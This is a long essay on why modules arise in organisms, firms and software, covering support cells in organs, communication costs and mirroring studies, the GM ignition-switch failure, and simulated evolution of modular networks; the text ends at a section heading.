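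Enzyme-making cells from the pancreas are hard to keep alive in a dish, which suggests that they depend on support from other cells. They need plenty of oxygen, a large supply of amino acids and some of the material that normally surrounds them. The cells most likely to support them are the stellate cells, which lie against the side of the enzyme-making cells where nutrients enter. Stellate cells are known to feed pancreatic cancer cells, but nobody has tested whether they feed healthy enzyme-making cells, so the decisive step in the argument about the pancreas is still a guess.

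Pavlicev and colleagues suggest testing this directly by comparing related cells in animals that do and do not gather them into an organ. Cells inside an organ should exchange more with their neighbours, be more active in their main function and die more readily when removed. In a related pattern, the cells that make the hormone calcitonin migrate into the thyroid in mammal embryos but stay near the gill slits in bony fish. In mammals, they may have joined the thyroid's own cells to share supporting cells.

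### Counting glia

Their other main example is the nervous system, whose supporting cells are called glia. Neurons use a lot of energy, and one kind of glial cell, the astrocyte, supplies them with lactate for fuel and with the raw material for an antioxidant. It also stores sugar for times of shortage. Pavlicev and colleagues add that glia have become more common as nervous systems have become more complex, making up 10 to 15 per cent of nervous system cells in fruit flies, 50 per cent in mice and up to 90 per cent in humans.

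The human figure is wrong. It matches an old belief that the brain has ten glial cells for every neuron, which *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016) traces through half a century of textbooks and papers. Newer counts give fewer than one glial cell per neuron. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, the average human brain has 86 billion neurons and 84 billion other cells, not all of them glia, so glia make up less than half. These totals are uncertain. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the number of neurons could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. Even with 61 billion neurons and 130 billion glia, the top of the range that the 2016 review found in the original evidence, the glial share would be only 68 per cent.

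The figure for mice also looks too high, since *The Networking Brain* reports that about two thirds of rodent brain cells are neurons. With both corrections, the share of glial cells still rises from flies to rodents to humans, but much less steeply. Single regions can differ from the whole brain. Plaza-Alonso, Alonso-Nanclares and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*, counted 1.5 glial cells per neuron in a part of the human cortex and 0.4 in a part of the mouse cortex. They chose regions that do not correspond to each other and warn against drawing evolutionary conclusions from the difference.

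In any case, complexity may not explain the rise. *Human astrocytes* cites reports that glia make up 80 per cent of the brain cells of elephants and whales. *All brains are made of this* compares many mammals and finds that the ratio of glia to neurons varies with the average size of the neurons, not their number. This could still fit the hypothesis if larger neurons need more upkeep. Pavlicev and colleagues consider what glia supply more important than how many there are, and the evidence for that does not depend on the count.

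### Few signals in a shared bloodstream

Specialised organs have to coordinate, and many do so through hormones in the blood. Blood carries a hormone to every organ, but only cells with the matching receptor respond. The organ that releases the hormone therefore does not need a separate connection to each organ that uses it. For this reason, a transplanted pancreas can control blood sugar even when it is placed in the pelvis and its nerves have been cut.

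The body controls blood glucose by feedback. When glucose rises, cells in the islets of the pancreas release insulin. Insulin makes muscle and fat take up glucose and makes the liver store it, so the level falls and the cells release less insulin. When the level falls too low, other islet cells release glucagon, which makes the liver put glucose back into the blood.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how little the organs have to exchange. Let G be the level of glucose in the blood, in millimoles per litre, and let 5 be the normal level. Every ten minutes the islets release 10 units of insulin for each millimole above normal, and each unit lowers the level by 0.02. So

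G after ten minutes = G − 0.02 × 10 × (G − 5),

and a fifth of the excess disappears at each step. If a meal raises the level to 9, it falls to about 7.0 after half an hour, 6.0 after an hour and 5.3 after two hours.

If the muscles, fat and liver respond only half as strongly, each unit of insulin lowers the glucose level by 0.01. Glucose then falls more slowly and is still at 6.1 after two hours. Because it stays high for longer, the islets release 400 units of insulin instead of 200 before it returns to normal. The pancreas has made up for a fault in other organs using only the glucose level, much as one thermometer per room was enough in Simon's building. But the islets would respond in the same way to a larger meal, so the glucose level alone cannot be used to tell which organ is at fault.

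An organ's interface with the rest of the body is very narrow in the number of different signals it carries but wide in the amount of material, because the same blood brings each organ its oxygen, sugar and amino acids and takes away its waste. Pavlicev and colleagues describe an organ as a specialised tissue plus the "plumbing" of vessels, nerves and tubes that connects it to the body. All cells need much the same basic supplies, so one bloodstream can serve very different organs. The bloodstream resembles the common interface Langlois describes, with which every module can communicate.

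### Specialists depend on one another

Specialisation makes parts more dependent on the rest of the system. Milne-Edwards thought that the more organs specialise, the more they have to cooperate. In the ring of four cells, a generalist can survive and reproduce alone, but a helper cut off from the others leaves no offspring, and a reproducing cell cut off from the helpers dies. *Division of labour as key driver of social evolution* (Taborsky, Fewell and colleagues, 2025) reports the same in animal societies, where mutual dependence makes specialisation increasingly hard to reverse.

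No organ can survive on its own. Surgeons have only hours to connect a pancreas removed for transplant to another blood supply, and one failing organ can cause others to fail. The pancreas can still be a module, because a module may depend completely on what comes through its interface, as long as a small, simple exchange is enough.

Specialisation does not guarantee such a simple interface, as the example of the surgeon and the anaesthetist showed. It also does not require a separate part for each job. *Parts as proxies* (2014) argues that natural selection tends to confine functions to particular parts, so that animals with more functions generally have more kinds of parts. But it allows that several functions can share one part, as they do in the pancreas.

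Organs that look separate can also be linked through their genes. Many organs contain fibroblasts, a type of supporting cell, and Pavlicev and colleagues cite evidence that selection on skin fibroblasts goes along with changes in the fibroblasts of the womb lining. Such links would make it harder for one organ to evolve without the other, unless each evolves its own supporting cells.

Accelerating returns can therefore explain why an animal has different kinds of cell, and shared upkeep may explain why some of them are grouped together. To explain why so few kinds of signal pass between the resulting organs, we also have to consider the resources that communication uses, including the wiring in brains.

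## The argument from communication costs: why firms have departments

In a firm, communication mainly uses people's time and attention. If every pair of people in a firm of 1,000 talked for one minute a week, each person would spend nearly 17 hours a week talking. If people talked only to the 19 others in a department of 20, they would each spend 19 minutes. On this view, firms have departments so that people who need to exchange a lot of information can do so easily and ignore nearly everyone else.

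In *Organization Design*, the organisation theorist Jay Galbraith (1974) set out to explain why organisations with uncertain work take different forms from those with routine work. He started from Herbert Simon's point that people can take in and think through only a limited amount of information. Managers can plan predictable work in advance, so staff follow rules and hardly need to consult anyone. When the work is uncertain, staff have to make decisions as they go, and they refer whatever the rules don't cover to a manager. If they refer too many cases, the managers can't keep up.

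An organisation in this position can increase the amount of information it handles, for example by improving its information systems or letting departments deal with each other directly. It can also reduce the amount of information it needs, either by keeping stock or by giving each group all the staff and equipment its task requires. A factory with a month's supply of steel does not have to hear from the purchasing department every day. Similarly, suppose ten groups each refer five problems a week to the same manager, who spends 50 hours on them at an hour each. If the groups have the staff and equipment to settle four in five of these problems themselves, the manager's work falls to 10 hours. Both methods narrow an interface, but both cost money, because the factory has to pay for steel it is not yet using and each group has to employ specialists it cannot keep fully busy.

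### Divisions that report a few figures

Large American companies regrouped their staff this way in the first half of the twentieth century. The business historian Alfred Chandler studied four of them in his 1962 book *Strategy and Structure*: General Motors, Du Pont, Standard Oil of New Jersey and Sears. According to London Business School's *Strategy and structure redux*, he concluded that growing product ranges led companies to replace departments for each function, such as manufacturing or sales, with more loosely coupled divisions.

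An invented example shows why the number of products matters. A firm makes cars, lorries and refrigerators, and has separate buying, manufacturing and selling teams for each. Teams that work on the same product have to agree on designs, quantities and delivery dates, while teams that do the same job for different products have less to discuss. Suppose each of the nine same-product pairs of teams has ten problems a week to settle, and each of the nine same-job pairs has one. Problems between teams in different parts of the firm may end up with top management. There are 90 of these a week if the firm has departments for buying, manufacturing and selling, but only nine if it has a division for each product.

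The firm now has three purchasing offices instead of one, and each buys a bit of everything. It has given up some specialisation to get narrower interfaces, so the arguments from communication costs and from specialisation can support different divisions of the same organisation.

Chandler thought the main advantage of divisions was that they freed the people responsible for the whole company from routine work. At General Motors, American Heritage reports, a general office supervised the divisions with the help of accurate, uniform data. The economist Oliver Williamson later explained why a few financial figures can be enough for this. A purchasing department has no profit of its own, so top managers can judge it only by looking into its work, and its head can pursue the department's interests even when this harms the firm. Divisions do have their own profits, so if one earns 12 per cent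 on its capital and another earns 6 per cent, head office can move money to the more profitable one without knowing how either makes its products.

Such a narrow interface hides the causes of a result. A return of 6 per cent may come from bad management, a bad year in the market or spending on a product that will pay off later, just as a high glucose level doesn't show which organ is at fault. The historical evidence is also weaker than it looks. According to Rediff, Chandler argued that adopting divisions early helped the four companies succeed. But he had picked four successful companies, so we can't learn from them how many others adopted divisions and failed. General Motors, the most famous of the four, later declined.

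### Private codes and common codes

Members of a department also save time by developing their own vocabulary. Purchasing staff might use "padder" for a supplier whose first quotation is always too high, but they would have to explain the word to someone in accounts payable. In *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2007) worked out when departments should have separate vocabularies, or "codes", and when they should share one.

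The basic trade-off is easiest to see if we measure message length in bits, the zeros and ones that computers send. Two departments, A and B, report on the same four kinds of event, but the events common in A are rare in B.

| Event | Probability in A | Probability in B | A's code | B's code | Shared code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 | 111 | 00 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 10 | 110 | 01 |
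| 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 110 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 111 | 0 | 11 |

With its own code, A needs 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits per message on average, and so does B. If both send equally many messages, the best shared code takes 2 bits per message. (If B used A's code, B's messages would average 2.625 bits.) Private codes therefore save 0.25 bits per message, but messages between the departments need translating. If a share r of all messages crosses between departments and each takes the equivalent of t bits to translate, private codes take fewer bits overall as long as r × t is less than 0.25. For example, if translating a message takes 2.5 bits, private codes save bits as long as fewer than one message in ten crosses between departments.

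Crémer and colleagues instead measure communication costs by the time a listener takes to work out what a word refers to. In their model, a salesman describes a client's problem to an engineer, and the two can learn only a limited number of words. The more problems a word covers, the longer the engineer takes to find out which one the client has. The best code therefore has precise words for common problems and vague words for rare ones.

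Suppose everyone can learn three words and the engineer's effort equals the number of events the word covers. Department A gives events 1 and 2 a word each and uses its third word for both 3 and 4, which together make up a quarter of its cases. Its average effort is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.25. Department B does the reverse, with one word for both 1 and 2, and its average is the same. If the departments share a code, the best one uses one word for events 2 and 3, and the average effort rises to 1.375.

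In return, departments with a shared code can help each other. In one of Crémer and colleagues' examples, two departments each have a salesman and an engineer, who can serve one client per period. Each salesman gets no clients with probability p, two with probability p, and otherwise one. If p is 1/4, departments with separate codes serve a total of 1.5 clients per period on average. With a shared code, an idle engineer can take the other department's extra client, and the average rises to 1.625.

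If one unit of the engineer's effort costs a fraction c of what a client is worth, profit is 1.5 × (1 − 1.25c) with separate codes and 1.625 × (1 − 1.375c) with a common one. The common code is more profitable when c is below about 0.35, because vague words then do little harm, and separate codes are more profitable when c is higher.

A firm can also keep separate codes and employ a manager to translate between them when necessary. In the model, this is best when the engineers' effort is moderately expensive and the manager is not. A compromise in which an engineer uses partly different words with each of two salesmen is never best in the model, because each word the engineer learns for only one of them takes the place of a word that would work with both. Crémer and colleagues admit that this result is too strong for real organisations, where engineers may be able to learn more words than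 salesmen.

They also predict that as computers make it easier to look things up, firms will adopt common codes and need fewer managers as translators. Their main examples fit this prediction. In 1994, Microsoft's business units each had their own financial categories, and the company had eighteen personnel databases that classified people differently. After it introduced common categories, managers could use one another's figures directly. The four companies that designed the B-2 bomber agreed on common rules for describing parts, which reduced their need for a single authority over all of them. These are favourable cases, and the Microsoft account comes from its own chief operating officer.

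Using separate codes without a translator can be disastrous. In April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing everyone on board. One of several misunderstandings behind the accident arose because the air force counted helicopters as "aircraft" and the army pilots did not.

### Products that resemble their makers

If people communicate mostly within their departments, the things they design may come to have the same divisions. The computer scientist Melvin Conway argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) that they must. Every part of a system has a group that designed it. If two parts work together, their groups must have communicated to agree on an interface. If the parts don't interact, the groups had nothing to agree on. A diagram of the system's parts and links should therefore match a diagram of the groups and their contacts,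 once parts designed by the same group are merged.

Conway's examples include a research organisation that assigned five people to write one compiler (a program that translates code for a computer) and three to write another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three. Conway recalls on his website that *Harvard Business Review* rejected the article because he had not proved his thesis. Fred Brooks, who had wanted all his programmers at IBM to see everything, later named the idea Conway's law.

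The proof has gaps. Two groups may communicate about many things without linking their parts of the system, and Conway conceded in a footnote that his claim might be trivially true, depending on what counts as negotiation. The useful version of his claim is the empirical one that people who communicate a lot tend to produce parts that depend heavily on one another. Researchers call this match "mirroring". It may arise because the organisation shapes the product, as Conway thought, or because managers put people together when their tasks depend on each other.

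### How common mirroring is

In *The mirroring hypothesis*, Colfer and Baldwin (2016) reviewed 142 studies. Of these, 68 examined whether the links in an organisation matched the dependencies in its work. The links could be communication, a shared workplace or a shared employer.

| Type of study | Number | Mirrored | Partly mirrored | Not mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industries | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
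| Within one firm | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 17 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Management of knowledge | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Alliances and consortia | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Open collaborative projects | 18 | 5 | 3 | 10 |

In the studies of firms and industries, 70 per cent found clear mirroring and only 8 per cent found none. In all seven industry studies, product designs became more modular before the industry split into more specialised firms. Open collaborative projects, mostly open-source software that anyone may help to write, were very different. In several of them, people outside any lasting group worked closely together for a short time. In others, a few central programmers worked on many modules. Colfer and Baldwin think digital tools let these people coordinate in new ways. If so, mirroring depends on communication being difficult, as we would expect from this section's argument.

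The other 74 studies examined whether mirroring helps, and 64 of them concerned firms. Mirrored organisations did well in 21 studies and badly in six, while unmirrored ones did well in 13 and badly in ten. A few studies reported more than one result. In another 20, firms did well with partial mirroring, which usually means they knew more than their own tasks required. A company that assembles aircraft engines from other firms' components, for instance, may need to understand how the components work.

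In all ten studies where unmirrored organisations did badly, managers had divided the work into modules before they understood how its parts affected one another. Ford tried to hand the design and testing of whole car modules to its suppliers quickly, and failed. Hyundai went more slowly and seemed to be succeeding. In five of the six failures of mirrored firms, the firms had organised themselves so closely around an existing design that they missed or could not adopt a new one that cut across their departments.

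Firms could also do well without mirroring. Some worked closely with suppliers through long-term relationships built on trust. Others made their products modular even though their own staff were in close contact. Black & Decker, for example, designed a wide range of power tools around standard components. Keeping modules separate in such firms takes deliberate effort, because people who can easily talk to each other tend to create links between parts that were meant to be separate.

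The counts are only a rough guide, because software accounts for 39 of the 142 studies and a small case study gets the same weight as a large statistical one. No study found that partial mirroring did badly, but Colfer and Baldwin suspect this is because researchers like to study successful firms.

### The same program from two kinds of organisation

Researchers can test whether the organisation affects the product by comparing products that do the same job but come from different kinds of organisation. In *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) matched open-source programs, whose contributors were spread over many countries and employers, with similar programs from small teams that worked closely together.

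They measured coupling by what they call propagation cost, the average percentage of a program's files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through a chain of other files. If file A uses file B and B uses C, a change to C can affect all three files, a change to B can affect A and B, and a change to A can affect only A. That is six of nine possible effects, so the propagation cost is 67 per cent.

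| Type of program | Open-source program | Propagation cost | Program from a close team | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux 2.1.32 | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% |
| Operating system | Linux 2.6.8 | 7.2% | XNU | 24.8% |
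| Database | MySQL | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% |

The open-source program was less tightly coupled in every pair, by up to a factor of six. Gnumeric, the most tightly coupled of the open-source programs, also had the fewest contributors, at 19. The arrangement of links often mattered more than their number. For example, StarCalc had a lower density of direct links than Gnumeric, but its links formed more chains through which changes could spread.

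This is compatible with the many open-source studies in which Colfer and Baldwin found no mirroring. MacCormack and colleagues compared whole programs with whole organisations, while most of those studies looked at whether people within a project who worked on connected pieces of code were also in contact with one another. A scattered community can produce a modular program even if its members don't stay within particular modules.

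The comparison also doesn't establish cause and effect. MacCormack and colleagues chose only large, successful open-source projects. Volunteers may be unable to keep a tangled program going, so tangled projects may have failed before anyone could study them. Close teams can produce modular software if they set out to. When volunteers found the code of the Mozilla web browser too complicated, a team at the software company Netscape rewrote it in a more modular form with the same functions.

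### What happened when offices closed

The pandemic changed how people communicated in thousands of organisations at once. In *Dynamic Silos*, Zuzul, Pahnke and colleagues (2025) analysed over 360 billion emails from 4,361 organisations, without looking at their contents. For each organisation and month, they built a network in which the strength of the link between two email accounts was the number of messages between them. They ignored emails to more than four recipients and included only organisations with more than 2,000 accounts. They then used a search program to look for the grouping of accounts with the highest modularity score, Q. Because the links had different strengths, this version of Q reflects how much people communicated as well as who contacted whom.

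Q was already high, between 0.64 and 0.77 in half of the networks. In January 2020 it was about the same as a year earlier, but after March it rose and stayed above its 2019 level. At Microsoft, which Zuzul and colleagues studied in more detail, it rose from 0.807 in February to 0.820 in March. Between the same months of 2019 it fell by 0.001. If the share of messages expected inside groups by chance did not change, the rise means that about 13 more messages per thousand stayed within a group. That shift is small for such a drastic change in working life, although it happened within a month.

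The rise in Q does not seem to come only from email recording conversations that people used to have in person. If the groups had always been this separate, Q should have risen only for the kinds of communication that replaced meetings in the office. At Microsoft, those were instant messages and video calls, and their Q rose by 0.025 and 0.036. But Q also rose for email and scheduled meetings, whose numbers soon returned to normal. The result was similar when Zuzul and colleagues used Microsoft's official organisation charts instead of letting the program find the groups. One of the seven parts of the company they examined changed in the opposite direction, but its staff ran the control centre during the crisis and needed contacts throughout the company.

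The groups also became less stable in 2020, as Q rose. Zuzul and colleagues measured stability by checking whether pairs of people in the same group were still together later, and whether pairs in different groups were still apart. They adjusted the measure for chance, so 1 means the groups stayed the same and 0 means they matched no better than random ones. People moved between groups more often, yet communicated less with people outside their current group.

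The rise in Q fits the argument from communication costs if working from home made contact with other departments harder, for example because people no longer met by chance in the corridor. But video calls made it easier to reach distant colleagues, and the pandemic changed much else, including what many firms had to do. The study measures communication, not whether the firms reached their goals. Zuzul and colleagues suggest that groups that are more separate might work more efficiently but come up with fewer new ideas, because new ideas often combine knowledge from different parts of a firm.

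## The argument for integration: what narrow interfaces cost

Warnings and new ideas often come from combining what people in different departments know. A narrow interface saves effort by leaving information out, but sometimes the system needs that information to reach its goal.

Suppose two departments each know ten facts about a product, and one particular fact from each would reveal a danger if someone combined them. If each department reports two facts to head office, head office can check only four of the 100 possible pairs, so it has a 4 per cent chance of seeing the dangerous one. If the departments send the same two facts to each other instead, each can compare what it receives with all ten of its own, and together they cover 36 pairs. The calculation assumes that nobody can tell in advance which facts matter, which is often true because a fact can look trivial until someone compares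 it with another.

### When the parts stay the same but fit together differently

Before Kim Clark worked with Carliss Baldwin on modules as options, he studied how a firm's departments can make it miss a change. In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) call an innovation architectural if it changes how a product's components fit together but keeps the basic idea behind each component.

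Their simplest example is a company that makes ceiling fans. It has separate groups for the motor, the blades and other parts, and they discuss whatever has mattered in the past. The people who design the controls learn to ask about the motor's power and ignore what it is made of. This saves time until the company tries to make a portable fan. The components are much the same, but the motor now sits in the room next to the blades, so its size and weight matter in new ways. The groups may keep discussing what mattered for ceiling fans and miss these changes.

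Henderson and Clark tested the idea on the makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers by shining light through a mask. They interviewed more than a hundred people and collected cost and sales data for every development project from 1962 to 1986. The industry went through five types of aligner, and the leader in one type never led in the next.

| Type of aligner | Leading firm | Its share of sales | Its share of the next type |
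|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Cobilt | 44% | None recorded |
| Proximity | Canon | 67% | 21% |
| Scanner | Perkin-Elmer | 78% | 10% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA | 55% | 12% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon | 70% | – |

In a contact aligner, the mask touches the wafer during exposure, which can damage the mask or contaminate the wafer. A proximity aligner holds the mask slightly above the wafer. Both machines have a mechanism that sets the gap between mask and wafer. A contact aligner uses it only to separate them during alignment, so the mechanism's accuracy hardly matters. In a proximity aligner, the mechanism must hold the mask parallel to the wafer at exactly the right height, and whether it can do so depends as much on how it connects to the rest of the machine as on its own design.

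Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973, when it introduced a model that could also work in proximity mode. Its engineers had only slightly modified the gap mechanism. When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed errors in processing the wafers, which had been the main cause of trouble with its contact aligners. Canon later introduced a much better proximity aligner, but a team at Kasper judged it by the usual criteria and concluded that it was a copy of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

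GCA made a similar mistake with Nikon's stepper, and had trouble catching up even after it recognised the threat. Nikon had changed how the optical system worked with the rest of the machine, but GCA had organised its engineers by component, and few people there were responsible for understanding that interaction.

Other things went wrong at these firms. Kasper, for instance, changed its top management several times. Henderson and Clark also chose the industry partly because it offered several examples of architectural innovation, so we can't infer from it how common the problem is. They also don't show that Canon or Nikon had fewer internal boundaries than the firms they overtook. The newcomers may simply have had departments that suited the new machines. The study is therefore better evidence against outdated modules than against modules in general. But it does expose a gap in the option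 argument, because modules make it easy to try new versions of a part but can make it harder to notice that the division into parts needs to change.

### The General Motors ignition switch

In February 2014, General Motors (GM) began recalling the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars because of a faulty ignition switch. GM first counted 13 deaths and, according to the Justice Department's *Manhattan US Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, later acknowledged 15. DW's *GM deal with investigators* (2015) reports 124 deaths linked to the defect.

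According to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* (2014), turning the Cobalt's ignition key from "run" to "accessory" should have taken a torque of at least 15 newton-centimetres, but the supplier reported values as low as 9.5. A driver's knee could therefore turn the key while the car was moving. This stalled the engine, cut the power steering and power brakes, and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash. The switch sent only its position to the car's electronics, so the signal for "accessory" was the same whether the driver had parked to listen to the radio or had knocked the key at speed.

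GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken more than a decade. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) and later testimony show how the company had divided up the facts.

| Who | What they knew | What they passed on |
|---|---|---|
| The switch's engineer | The switch was below specification, and he approved a stiffer one in 2006 | An approved part, whose number stayed the same after the change |
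| Engineers and committees dealing with stalls, 2004–06 | Drivers could turn off the engine by accident | A customer convenience problem, and advice to dealers about heavy key rings |
| An engineer tracking airbag failures, from 2007 | Airbags had failed in Cobalts, but not in those made after the 2007 model year | A chart of the cases |
| Lawyers, from 2006 | Claims from crashes | Settlements, and in 2011 a request for another investigation |

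The engineers who dealt with the stalls thought drivers could still steer to the side of the road. They debated whether each possible repair was worth its cost because they did not know that the airbags would fail, as Valukas told the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014). Insurance Journal (2014) reports that a product safety team tried to reproduce the complaints by driving around a company car park.

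GM even had a committee of people from different vehicle systems, so that they could recognise when a problem in one system affected another. In March 2005 they received a presentation with two "best solutions", neither of which improved the switch. A February notice to dealers had mentioned stalling. According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), GM left the word "stall" out of a later bulletin because it might suggest a safety problem.

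In 2007 federal regulators asked GM about the airbags. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016) records that the team that looked for the causes of faults declined to investigate. The task passed to an engineer who worked with the lawyers defending GM against claims. He came to suspect the switch, and in 2009 he asked its engineer whether it had changed and was told it had not. The unchanged part number and the false answer hid the change to the switch, which was the best clue, because a switch that was the same in every car could not explain why the airbag failures had stopped.

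The regulators also received information through a narrow interface. Carmakers sent them early warnings sorted into 23 broad categories, and the Center for Auto Safety found reports of this one defect filed under steering, electrical system, airbag, brakes and "unknown".

A Wisconsin state trooper, Keith Young, solved the problem with far less information. While investigating a 2006 crash that killed two teenage girls, he found the switch in the accessory position and the airbags still folded. He also found five complaints to regulators about stalling Cobalts, along with GM's bulletin to dealers, and concluded that the switch had disabled the airbags. GM had a copy of his report by 2007, but none of its engineers investigating the switches reported seeing it until 2014. GM did not learn that the switch had changed until 2013, when an expert working for a victim's family compared an old one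 with a new one.

Defenders of modules can object that GM broke the rules of modular design, since a changed part is supposed to get a new part number. A new number would have helped the later investigators, but the engineers of 2004 would still have missed the connection between the switch and the airbags.

Poor communication also explains only part of GM's failure. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said the company had "operated in silos", according to WardsAuto's *GM Pledges to Fix Safety ‘Failures,’ But Questions Remain*. But the Center for Auto Safety (2014) accused Valukas of leaving out evidence that top managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. GM also admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect from spring 2012 to about February 2014, according to *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*. Narrow interfaces explain the years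 before 2012 much better than they explain this failure to disclose.

### How much to divide

Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulated designers did badly with both too many modules and too few. With too many, a design can keep changing without improving. Suppose one team designs a plug with two pins and another designs a socket for three. Both teams notice the mismatch and change their own part to fit the other's, so the plug now has three pins and the socket takes two. If they keep reacting at the same time, they never finish, whereas a single team could fix the problem in one step. But a single team responsible for the whole design can test only one change where ten teams could test ten, and it may settle on a mediocre design.

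The business scholar Clayton Christensen argued that how modular a product should be depends on how good it already is. While it isn't good enough for its customers, firms that design all the parts together win, because they can fit each part closely to the others. Once the product is better than most customers need, buyers care more about price and choice, and modular designs win.

Suppose customers need a machine that scores at least 80 for performance, and an integrated one scores 100. A modular one has five parts, and fitting each one to a standard interface reduces performance by 5 per cent. It scores 100 × 0.95⁵, or about 77, so customers buy the integrated machine even if it is more expensive. If better technology then raises both scores by 30 per cent, to 130 and about 101, both machines are good enough and customers buy the cheaper one.

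Leo (2022), in *Breaking Mirror for the Customers*, tested a related idea on 173 firms that build computers. All used the same standard architecture and could buy ready-made components, but those whose customers demanded high performance or reliability were less likely to do so. Leo argues that such firms need to tune the components to one another, which requires knowing how they work inside, the opposite of information hiding. Leo's examples also fit both halves of Christensen's claim. Shimano came to dominate the market for bicycle drivetrains with tightly coupled parts, while Sun Microsystems lost the market for powerful workstations to cheaper machines made from standard parts. But the survey compares firms at one point in time, so it can't show whether the advantage shifts as products improve.

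Reliability is a particular problem because designers can't list every interaction in advance. In *Products and Organizations, Mirrors in a Funhouse*, Liu (2015) points out that some interactions appear only once people are using the product. Henderson and Clark describe a carmaker that designed a bonnet in a new, lighter steel and found that it vibrated with the engine. The usual design methods had always worked with ordinary steel, though nobody quite knew why.

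### Links between organs

Organs that look separate on a map of blood vessels and nerves may depend on the same genes. In Marfan syndrome, a fault in the gene for one connective-tissue protein can lengthen the limbs, displace the lens of the eye and weaken the aorta, the body's main artery. Biologists call genes that affect many traits pleiotropic. Using one protein in many places means the body doesn't have to make a different one for each organ, but a mutation that improves one organ may harm another.

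Organs also share blood, and failure can spread through it. Doctors call the combined failure of heart and kidneys cardiorenal syndrome. A weak heart pumps less blood to the kidneys, which respond to the low flow by retaining salt and water, much as they do after bleeding or dehydration. This helps restore blood volume after bleeding, but in heart failure it adds to the volume the heart already struggles to pump, and the rising pressure in the veins damages the kidneys in turn.

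Both sides can use this example. The kidneys respond wrongly because low blood flow carries too little information about its cause, which supports the argument for integration. But the damage spreads because the two organs depend on the same blood, and defenders of modules would count that as a drawback of coupling.

### Keeping modules and still joining the facts

Keeping the departments and giving someone the job of connecting them is not enough if that person lacks the decisive fact, as the members of GM's 2005 committee did. Barra told the House committee that a vehicle's chief engineer is responsible for integrating the whole car, but has to rely on others because a car has 30,000 parts. That makes about 450 million pairs of parts, far more than anyone could check. After the recall, GM created a product integrity organisation to test how subsystems work, appointed a vice president for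 vehicle safety and added 35 safety investigators. These changes may help.

Firms can also employ staff who know more than their own tasks require. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt argued in 2001, from a study of aircraft engine makers, that firms which buy in components should still employ people who understand them. Technologies advance at different speeds, and a new component can disrupt the rest of the engine in ways its supplier doesn't foresee. Their argument fits Colfer and Baldwin's review, in which many firms did well with partial mirroring. However, a firm that does this pays for the same knowledge twice, so it gives up some of the savings from specialisation.

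A third possibility is to redraw the boundaries, but the firm has to notice the problem first, and Kasper never did. Henderson and Clark add that established firms are tempted to modify their old communication channels because building new ones is expensive, and that they may not know which ones to modify. New boundaries will also separate some people who used to talk to each other.

### Where the four positions part

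The four views differ on what causes modules. If modules exist because they make change easier, they should be most common in systems that have to keep changing. If they exist because they allow specialisation, they should appear where tasks interfere with each other. If they exist because they reduce the resources spent on communication, they should appear where links take a lot of resources. Supporters of integration expect few modules unless something forces a system to divide, partly because tangled solutions to a problem tend to outnumber modular ones. A system with a fixed task, compatible subtasks and links that take no resources is a good test, because none of the three arguments for modules gives a reason to expect them there.

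They also differ on what counts as a module. The Cobalt's switch sent the electronics little more than its position, so the switch and the airbags were separate modules if the test is how much passes between parts. But a weak spring in the switch could stop the airbags from working, so they were not separate if the test is whether a change in one part affects another.

The disagreement about the drawbacks of narrow interfaces is the hardest to settle. A firm can estimate the burden of setting up modules, replacing specialists and translating private vocabularies. It can't easily count the times when different groups each held part of a warning and nobody combined the parts. Email records show that groups in firms grew more separate in 2020, but they don't show whether those firms missed anything as a result.

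## What makes modules arise: evidence from simulated evolution and trained networks

On a computer, researchers can keep a task fixed, put no penalty on links and see whether modules appear anyway. They can then add one possible cause at a time.

### The retina task

Much of the evidence comes from one small task. A network receives eight black or white pixels, arranged in two rows of four. Certain patterns in the left half count as an "object", and a slightly different set counts in the right half. The network has to determine whether both halves contain an object. It could process each half separately and then combine the two yes-or-no results, so the task has two natural parts with a very narrow interface.

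Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon used this task in 2005 to evolve small networks with a genetic algorithm. When the goal stayed the same, the networks that evolved were not modular. They then alternated between two goals, "left and right" and "left or right". These are modularly varying goals, because they share the same two subproblems. Under these changing goals, the networks evolved one module for each half of the picture, plus a small final part that changed whenever the goal did.

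Logic circuits gave the same result. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) show a ten-gate circuit with no recognisable parts, which evolved under a fixed goal, and an eleven-gate circuit with three modules, which evolved while the goal switched every 20 generations. Populations with alternating goals also reached a perfect solution in fewer generations than those with a fixed goal, and this advantage was larger for harder goals. Modules usually did not evolve when goals changed at random and shared no subproblems.

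### Why tangled solutions normally win

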